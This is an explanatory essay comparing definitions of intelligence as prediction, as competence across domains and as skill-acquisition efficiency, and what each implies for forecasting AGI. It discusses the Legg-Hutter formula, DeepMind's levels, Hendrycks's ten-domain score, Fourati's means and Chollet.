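# Intelligence as prediction and as general capability, and what each definition implies for AGI forecasts

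## What the definitions are for and what a forecast needs from them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with broad ability at roughly human level or above. Researchers, companies and forecasters disagree about what it requires, partly because they disagree about what intelligence is. Many equate general intelligence with competence across many domains. Others emphasize learning, and ask how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Still others equate intelligence with prediction. In their view, an intelligent system anticipates what the world will do next and, in some versions, its own actions. Anyone who forecasts when AGI will arrive relies on one of these ideas, whether or not they say so. Their choice affects which evidence matters, what date they predict and which line of research seems likely to lead to AGI.

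When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its executives suggested that this could be the moment when AI equaled human capabilities (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, treated this remark as marketing. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, a scholarly body, compared Astra's results with several decades of proposed tests and pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

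More test results would not necessarily have helped. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, put the question to several researchers that month. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because they could do things they weren't directly trained to do. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness denies that today's models qualify, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet to become as capable as they are. Both men know how developers build language models, and neither disputes the other's facts. They disagree because Agüera y Arcas judges a system by its breadth and Bach by how much it can do with little data and computing power. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether AGI is decades away, near or already here.

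### Narrow AI, general AI and the origin of the term

Narrow AI does one task, or a small family of tasks, well. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that "AGI" caught on among researchers who thought such projects had drawn the field away from its original goal of building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative for everybody else's work, and points out that many of the narrow projects later advanced the field.

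Breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator has superhuman ability in a narrow domain. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Breadth also comes in degrees, since no system is good at everything. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. She argues that different abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly for the long term. If she is right, a single score for general intelligence averages abilities that do not rise together.

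The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper on the arms race that molecular manufacturing and AI might set off. Gubrud defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could take a person's place in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Later quotations tend to drop the words "industrial or military", including those in Google DeepMind's framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) and in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026). Without those words, the definition seems to be about cognition in general, but Gubrud's standard is whether a machine can replace human brains in work such as running a mine or planning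 a battle. Gubrud adds that the machine need not be conscious.

The paper had little influence, and the term arose a second time. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI under the working title "Real AI". In an interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalls that title as too edgy, since narrow AI is real too. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, dates this to "2002 or so"; Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, give 2001. The editors saw drawbacks in the obvious alternative, "strong AI", because it implied that existing systems were weak and because it already had a meaning in the philosophy of mind. "General" had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the common element that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on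 one mental test tend to do well on others.

Their book described AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve problems that were unknown when the systems were built. Gubrud's definition does not include self-understanding or explicitly require learning to solve new problems. The definitions therefore already differed on the main points of later disagreement within about ten years of the term's first appearance. In the same period, Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence mathematically as success across many environments.

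### How to judge a definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out a method for comparing definitions of unclear concepts, most fully in a book of 1950 on probability. He called it explication, which consists in "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one", in the wording that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* quotes. The inexact concept is the explicandum, and the exact one that takes its place is the explicatum. Carnap asked four things of the replacement:

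- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one.
- Exactness: the rules for its use are clear enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it figures in many general statements, such as empirical laws.
- Simplicity: among candidates that do equally well on the other counts, the simplest wins.

Each of these is a matter of degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* stresses, and they can conflict. People once called whales fish, but zoologists dropped that usage because a concept of fish without whales served biology better. The International Astronomical Union similarly defined a planet in 2006 as a body that orbits the Sun, is nearly round and has cleared the neighborhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets. Astronomers had adopted a sharper concept that kept most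 of the old one; they had not discovered that the old word was false of Pluto. We can therefore usefully ask whether an explication is more satisfactory than its competitors, but asking whether it is right or wrong "makes no good sense", as Carnap put it (quoted in Chen 2026, *On the universal definition of intelligence*).

Definitions of AGI vary widely in how well they meet these criteria. According to reporting that Kahn describes, Microsoft's 2023 contract with OpenAI defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This definition is exact and simple, but it has little similarity to what anyone meant by the term before. A company could earn the money from a narrow product, and a fully general system that its makers gave away would never qualify. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book is close to ordinary use but inexact, because nobody can say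 what a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding is. Burnell and colleagues give up simplicity for exactness, proposing to compare a system with a representative sample of adults on ten cognitive faculties. They have only partly achieved that exactness, since they say good tests are scarce for several of the ten, including learning and attention.

When his contemporaries were attacking one another's definitions of probability, Carnap looked at what each of them was trying to define. He found that they were using one word for two concepts: the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and the relative frequency of an event in the long run. No broader concept covered both, so much of the dispute was not a real disagreement. Chen applies the four criteria to six definitions of intelligence, from IQ scores to predictive ability, in search of one that fits both people and machines. That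 search may succeed, but "intelligence" may instead be like "probability", with competence and prediction as separate concepts that share a name.

Peter Strawson objected that explication does not solve a philosophical problem but changes the subject. Carnap replied that many such problems arise only from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when someone states them precisely. Whatever its merits in philosophy, Strawson's objection has some force for forecasts. If a worker asks when AI will be able to do her job, the exact date on which a model completes a set of puzzles does not answer her question. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that purposes and values enter every definition of AGI, for instance when a definition counts only economically valuable work or leaves out physical tasks. It is right that no neutral definition exists. But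 once someone has said what a definition is for, how well it serves that purpose is no longer a matter of taste.

### What developers train and what benchmarks measure

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model receives a large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. The average error that remains is the model's loss. Predicting text well takes much more than grammar, because the next token often depends on facts about the world.

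Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. Developers train the model on examples of good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward, such as writing a correct proof or a working program. After this stage, the model has been trained to succeed at tasks as well as to predict text.

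A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its results mislead when the answers were in the model's training data, so Burnell and colleagues want test items kept private. They also want people to take the same tests under the same conditions. They advise testers to score the whole system, including its tools and the harness, which is the software that connects the model to the task. They concede that a person would then seem to become more intelligent on picking up a calculator. The harness can have a large effect on scores. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

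### Target, indicator and rule

An AGI forecast has three parts. The target is the event that the forecast gives a date or probability for. The indicator is a quantity that people can track today, such as a benchmark score. The rule specifies which values of the indicator make the target likely, and when.

The definition of AGI directly determines what a forecast predicts. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to $1 billion in value. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered. In the same conversation, Kahn reports, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Only one of these answers made headlines, but they are consistent because they are forecasts for different targets.

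What counts as an indicator also depends on the definition. Someone who defines intelligence as competence will watch scores on many kinds of task, while someone who defines it as learning will watch how few attempts a system needs on a task it has never met. If intelligence is defined as prediction, the natural measure is prediction error. A single score can be relevant to several of these definitions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC-AGI-3 requires an agent to explore, build a model that predicts outcomes, find its own goals and plan. A high score is some evidence of all these abilities together, but it does not show which of them improved.

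Indicators also become less useful as models improve. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By November 17, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%. ARC Prize warns against taking a perfect score as proof of AGI. The benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models, and people disagree as much as before about what counts as AGI.

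The rule for combining scores across faculties is the easiest part of a definition to overlook. Suppose a system outperforms 99% of people on nine faculties and 5% of people on the tenth. Two forecasters who agree on these scores and on the list of faculties can still disagree about whether AGI is here. One who requires an average percentile of 50 will say it is, because the system's average is 89.6. One who requires at least 50 on every faculty will say it is not, and will care only about progress on the tenth.

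Part of the rule concerns how strongly new evidence should count, and Carnap distinguished two senses in which evidence can confirm a hypothesis. Let H be the hypothesis that AGI arrives by a certain year and E a new result. E confirms H incrementally if it makes H more probable than it was, so that P(H | E) > P(H). E confirms H absolutely only if P(H | E) exceeds some fixed threshold, such as one half. A result that raises the probability from 5% to 15% triples it but leaves AGI by that year unlikely. One commentator can therefore call the result a major step toward AGI while another says that AGI by that year is still improbable, and both can be correct.

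### Five test cases

Five cases separate the definitions more clearly than abstract argument does.

The first is a chess engine. It beats every human player by looking ahead at possible moves and estimating how good the resulting positions are, but it can do nothing outside chess. Anyone who requires breadth can easily rule it out, while anyone who equates intelligence with prediction must explain why predicting so well in chess should count for so little.

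A weather model uses the present state of the atmosphere to compute its state hours or days ahead, far more accurately than a person could. It predicts the behavior of a large part of the physical world, but it has no goals and takes no actions.

The third case is a language model that has only been pretrained. Its range is very wide, since it can continue a legal brief, a recipe or a physics lecture, but it has no stable tendency to help or to finish anything. A user who types a question may get an answer or five more questions in the same style, because both are plausible continuations.

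The fourth is the same model after its developers have trained it to act as an agent that uses tools to complete tasks. It writes and runs programs, checks the results and tries again. Most of its knowledge came from pretraining, but much of its success at tasks appears only with the later training. Whether that training made the model more intelligent or only made its intelligence usable depends on the definition of intelligence.

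The last case is a person in the first week of an unfamiliar job. She fails at tasks that a colleague finds trivial and is bad at predicting what customers and machines will do. A test of her current skill at the job would rank her below a simple program written for it. Within a few months she does the work well, with little instruction and a tiny fraction of the data used to train a language model. From the first day, she also has some idea of what she cannot yet do and knows when to ask for help.

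## Intelligence as competence across many domains

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the broadest competence definition. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and other experts, looked for common features, and concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They leave out mental abilities such as memory, reasoning and planning, which they regard as possible causes of intelligence, because a machine might succeed by means that people do not have.

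### The Legg-Hutter formula

To make the definition exact, Legg and Hutter use the standard reinforcement learning framework. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, sees the result, and receives a dollar if the guess was right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent detects this and changes its guess. The goal is part of the environment because the agent's task is to collect whatever reward the environment offers.

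An agent's intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards in all environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
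- E is the set of environments that count. It contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

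A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is low for a string of a trillion zeros and high for a long random string, which no program much shorter than the string can print. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

The weights must be unequal, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and so reward people for preferring simple patterns, as the weights in the formula do for agents.

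If a coin game has complexity 3 and a maze has complexity 10, the coin game has a weight of 2^(−3), or 1/8, and the maze has a weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, so the coin game counts 128 times as much. An agent that earns the full reward in the coin game and nothing in the maze gets 0.125 from the pair, while an agent with the opposite results gets about 0.001. Raising the expected reward in the coin game from 0.50 to 0.51 adds more to the total than raising it from 0 to 1 in the maze.

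Complex environments far outnumber simple ones, but the weights of all environments add up to no more than 1, so those above some level of complexity together have almost no weight. The measure still gives weight to difficult tasks, because a simple environment can be difficult. For example, a short program can require the agent to find the prime factors of enormous numbers. Conversely, Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

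Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure. If describing chess took 200 bits, the game's weight would be less than 10^(−60), and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. A weather model also scores poorly because, even if we treat its forecasts as actions and reward it for accuracy, it specializes in one environment.

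A language model that has only been pretrained has wide knowledge but no tendency to seek reward, so it scores well only where a plausible continuation of the text happens to earn reward. Training it to act as an agent raises V in many environments, so post-training makes the model more intelligent by this definition.

The new employee does well because V adds up reward over the whole interaction. Her early mistakes lose her a little reward, and her fast learning gains her much more. Legg and Hutter say that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. But their formula does not separate the two, because an agent whose designers built in the right knowledge can score as highly as one that had to learn it. François Chollet tries to separate them by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills.

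### Why the formula cannot rank real systems

Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can compute K in general. The length of any program that describes an environment is an upper limit on the environment's complexity. Proving that no shorter program exists would require knowing what every shorter program eventually does, and some of them may run forever. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition and accept that K can only be approximated.

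A deeper problem is that K depends on the choice of computer. The shortest program for a task depends on the machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They argue that the choice matters little, because any universal computer can simulate any other with a fixed extra program, so changing the machine alters each K by at most a constant number of bits. But a constant number of bits in K becomes a constant factor in the weights, and that factor may be large. Another machine might give the coin game a complexity of 10 and the maze a complexity of 3. Neither figure would have changed by more than 7 bits, but the maze would now count 128 times as much as the coin game, and the maze specialist would overtake the coin specialist.

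*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved how far such reversals can go. The paper studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed and that achieves the highest possible Υ if the measure uses the same reference machine as the agent. Suppose AIXI's first action is to move left. In one environment, moving left first means zero reward forever, and any other first move means full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment almost all the weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, and every agent that starts differently scores close to 1.

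Leike and Hutter also showed that an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score. The environment that favors this agent behaves normally until the agent does something, and then gives no more reward. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter accept that these machines are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory general test of naturalness that would exclude them. One proposal is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine with a short program, and vice versa, but then the standard machine has to be chosen, which raises the same problem. The choice of machine matters less for prediction. In Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of predicting sequences, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess and can correct itself, whereas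 an agent that wrongly expects disaster from an action may never try it and so never discover the mistake.

The formula therefore cannot be used as a forecasting indicator. It is exact and simple in Carnap's sense, but it cannot rank real systems until someone decides which environments matter and how much. Most later definitions of intelligence as competence base that decision on what people can do.

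### People as the standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, uses "general intelligence" for whatever human brains have, and chimpanzee brains lack, that lets people learn to do many kinds of things evolution did not prepare them for. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but people have learned to build both, along with bridges and spacecraft. An AGI would have the same capacity, including for domains that its designers never considered.

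On this account, a general system could in principle learn a very wide range of domains and still be worse than people at most of them. Generality is also distinct from the g factor, which describes differences among people. By analogy, someone trying to build the first airplane should ask how birds stay in the air, and would learn little from a statistical study of why some pigeons fly faster than others.

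Yudkowsky illustrates what generality adds with a game of Go. A Go program chooses among legal moves. A general system with the same goal might plan to wake its opponent with phone calls, having worked out that people need sleep and that tired players make mistakes. To find this plan, it would have to combine knowledge from several unrelated domains.

If many domains share the same underlying problems, as Yudkowsky thinks, then progress on those problems should improve many abilities at once. A forecaster who accepts this has reason to expect AI to become broadly capable fairly suddenly. But this account provides no threshold for how many domains are enough and no way to recognize the shared capacity before its effects appear.

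Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They separate performance, or how well a system does a task, from generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can do. Above "No AI", the scale has five levels of performance:

| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
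| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all people |

Each level can apply to a narrow or a general system. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify the Go program AlphaGo as Virtuoso Narrow AI and the general systems of about 2024 as only Emerging AGI. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the principles behind Morris and colleagues' scale include judging a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, and counting its potential even if nobody has put it to use.

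On this scale AGI has five possible dates, one for each level, so a forecast is incomplete without a level. Someone who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, as Agüera y Arcas does, may be describing Emerging AGI, while someone who expects it decades from now may mean Virtuoso AGI.

The scale also has several grades of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general, and it does not specify which tasks "most tasks" includes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the relation between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks.

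The difficulty of reaching the Competent level also depends heavily on who the "skilled adults" are. If they are the people who practice the skill in question, a Competent AGI would have to match the median translator at translation, the median programmer at programming, and so on through most of the list, which no single person could do. The new employee would not reach the Competent level even at her own job in her first week.

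In the 2026 framework of Burnell and colleagues, the comparison group is instead a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is a much easier standard for specialized skills such as programming, which most people in the sample cannot do at all. The framework also replaces the undefined range of tasks with ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

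To evaluate a system, testers give it and the human sample the same broad set of tasks for each of ten faculties, then record what percentage of the people it outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues discuss three hypothetical profiles of these ten results. A system below the human median on any faculty will probably fail at some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions from that.

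The framework measures speed separately because speed depends partly on hardware and networks. It also separates what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. The published framework describes how to measure a system, but the profiles in the paper are illustrations rather than actual measurements.

### Ten domains and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, did assign scores. They define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its cognitive abilities. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence. Psychologists derived it from a century of test results using factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory places a general factor at the top, broad abilities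 such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and built their ten domains from the rest.

Each domain is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding other people's beliefs, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. In the adaptation test, the system sorts cards by an unstated rule that it must infer from feedback on its choices. The definition specifies tasks and gives examples but does not set fixed questions, so that testers can use the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to game, but it also allows two careful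 testers to reach different totals.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
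| Total | 27% | 57% |

Reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning account for 17 of the 30 points that separate the two models, and vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, account for another 10. Storage, retrieval and speed did not improve. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a mix of great strengths and severe weaknesses a jagged profile.

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could retain new information from one session to the next. In a typical test, the system must summarize the end of a draft that the user showed it the day before. Developers partly make up for this weakness by giving the model a very long text to work from, such as an entire codebase, and so using working memory in place of long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that this one takes a lot of computation, fails on tasks that need weeks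 of accumulated experience, and can make a system look more general than it is.

The test cases score very differently under this definition than under Legg and Hutter's formula. A chess engine or a weather model would score almost nothing, but so would any system that could not take the tests, even if it succeeded at many things by other means. The new employee would score about as well on her first day as a year later, because Hendrycks and colleagues measure basic abilities and exclude specialized know-how. For the same reason, they warn that the score does not directly predict automation. An AGI by this definition might still need training before it could do her job.

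Both scores are old. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November, used the original table. The 57% figure is therefore weak evidence of how close AI is to this standard today.

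A newer score would also miss some of the progress. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so later models cannot score higher there, however much they improve. The score is capped by design because the target is a well-educated adult. The total can therefore stay the same while AI advances quickly in the domains where it is strongest.

### How to combine the domains

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten domain scores, which is equivalent to taking their arithmetic mean. They recommend publishing the whole profile as well, because the total can mislead. A system with 100% in nine domains and 0% in memory storage would score 90% and still suffer from what they call "amnesia". The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give the same system 0. The results differ because only the arithmetic mean lets strength in other domains compensate for a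 score of zero in one.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that it mostly cannot. People's reasoning depends on their working memory, for example, and the weakest part of an engineered system often limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine that its weakest components hold back, though their total allows full compensation. Fourati replaces the arithmetic mean with a family of means, in which s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores and p sets how much compensation the mean allows:

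M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p = 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and at p = −1 it is the still stricter harmonic mean. As p decreases without limit, M(p) approaches the lowest score. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of M(p) over all p from −1 to 1. For the system with nine perfect scores and one zero, it is between 35% and 40%.

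| Method of combining scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence measure | 7% | 24% |

Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the published 57%. The geometric mean of 16% needs more caution, because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, which makes its true geometric mean zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero.

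Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which is closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because the scales are unrelated, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed the ARC-AGI-2 scores without affecting the 24%. Fourati also applies the method to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but uses 17 ordinary benchmarks instead of the ten domains, so those results are not scores on the same definition.

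The choice of mean greatly changes how progress looks. If a successor to GPT-5 reached 30% on memory storage and improved at nothing else, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, and the geometric mean from 0 to about 54%. A forecaster extrapolating the arithmetic mean would see a small step on a steady path, while one relying on the geometric mean would see a leap after years without progress.

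Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, avoid some of this difficulty by asking what kind of advance each missing ability needs. In their view, ordinary research and engineering will probably be enough for every ability except memory storage, which needs a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a model scoring above 95% would be publicly released by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had increased his confidence. A system can average above 95% only if it scores above 50% in every domain, so high scores elsewhere cannot offset a complete failure in one domain.

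Measures that forbid compensation altogether can also give absurd results. A blind person would score zero on most of the visual tasks, and if a tester gave her zero for the whole domain, the geometric mean would put her general intelligence at zero. The arithmetic mean would take away only 10 points, but it would still place her below the threshold for general intelligence. The strict measures are plausible for memory and reasoning, which nearly all other work depends on, but not for the senses, which people can often do without. A good rule would therefore have to distinguish the indispensable domains from the rest, and neither the equal weights nor Fourati's formula does so.

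### Measuring generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to stop measuring intelligence altogether. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI. Generality is the assumption that a system should do well at a wide range of tasks. Stability means that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and realism that a real underlying property called intelligence explains success. They would keep only generality, which they define as average performance:

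G(M) = the expected value of f(M, t), for tasks t drawn from a distribution Q

Here f(M, t) is the score of model M on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q is the probability distribution over tasks. The formula has no term for a hidden quality inside the model.

They found that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles did not reliably rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, or on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. The LMArena result is limited evidence, because voters may prefer an answer for its style. But the results on practical tasks count against using one kind of puzzle to measure general capability.

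Dhar and colleagues also give a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" that serves all three games and does not find one. The third optimizes performance across the games and succeeds. This shows that one can pursue generality without believing in a common underlying ability, but such an ability could still exist, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the three games make incompatible demands.

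Their definition has the same main difficulty as Legg and Hutter's, which takes almost the same form. If the tasks are environments, f is expected reward and the weights in Q are proportional to 2^(−K), the two measures rank agents identically. Someone has to choose Q, and a different choice can reverse the ranking, just as a different reference machine can. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but a sample can only represent a particular population of tasks, and employers, scientists and schoolteachers would choose different populations.

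Dhar and colleagues recognize that an average can hide important differences. Of two models with the same average, one might fail only on the hardest tasks and the other on trivial ones. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty and measure how widely a model's successes spread along that scale. A model counts as more general if the spread is narrow, with reliable success up to some difficulty and failure beyond it. Taken alone, this measure rates a model that solves every task up to difficulty 20 as less general than one that stops at difficulty 10, because its successes are spread more widely. The measure makes sense only alongside a separate measure of how difficult a task the model can solve.

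The best reply to the proposal is that a common underlying factor, if one exists, allows predictions about tasks outside the sample, which an average cannot do. Dhar and colleagues prove that testing on many tasks gives better guarantees about new ones, but only if the new tasks come from the same distribution. A forecaster usually wants to know about work that no benchmark covers. If models that do well on some tests also do well on quite different ones, their scores are evidence about that work too, and it is reasonable to look for a shared cause. Psychologists arrived at g this way, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that the debate about AGI has largely ignored their work.

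The evidence for such a factor in AI systems appears to be weakening. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 language models on 12 tests and found that the models' abilities were interrelated. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports a later analysis of four benchmarks, in which a single dimension accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models from 2023 and 2024. Its share fell to 64% once the data included reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer. The leading dimension went from 15 times as large as the next one to 1.8 times as large.

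Four benchmarks are too few to be conclusive, and a statistical factor shows that scores vary together but not what inside the models causes this. But if the pattern holds more widely, forecasters could learn a good deal about the models of 2023 from a single score for general ability, and can learn considerably less about later models that way.

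## Generality as the ability to learn new skills

Test scores show what a system can do but not how it gained that ability. Two systems can have the same scores even if one needed a few hours of practice and the other needed millions of worked examples. Definitions of intelligence as the ability to learn treat that difference as the essential one. The idea is old. Chen cites the psychologist Woodrow, who called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, developed the idea most fully for machines.

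### Why skill alone does not show intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) begins with why we treat skill as a sign of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. This inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill another way. Deep Blue's builders learned how to make a chess computer, but neither the computer nor what they learned was much use beyond similar board games.

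Developers can give a machine skill without giving it any general ability to learn. One way is to build in the knowledge. If an engineer solves a problem from an IQ test and writes the solution as a program, the program will solve that kind of problem, but the intelligence was the engineer's. Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper that someone uses to write down a proof.

The other way is to supply data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and always copy the move from the stored situation most like the present one. With enough recorded play it could master that game, but it could not play a different one. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found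 strategies that reliably beat it.

If developers can raise a system's skill at a task by giving it more knowledge or data, skill at a task they knew about in advance is poor evidence of intelligence. Chollet concludes that a test must account for both and measure how much new skill the system gains from what it knew and what it was shown. The tasks must also be new to the developers, who may otherwise have done the adapting themselves.

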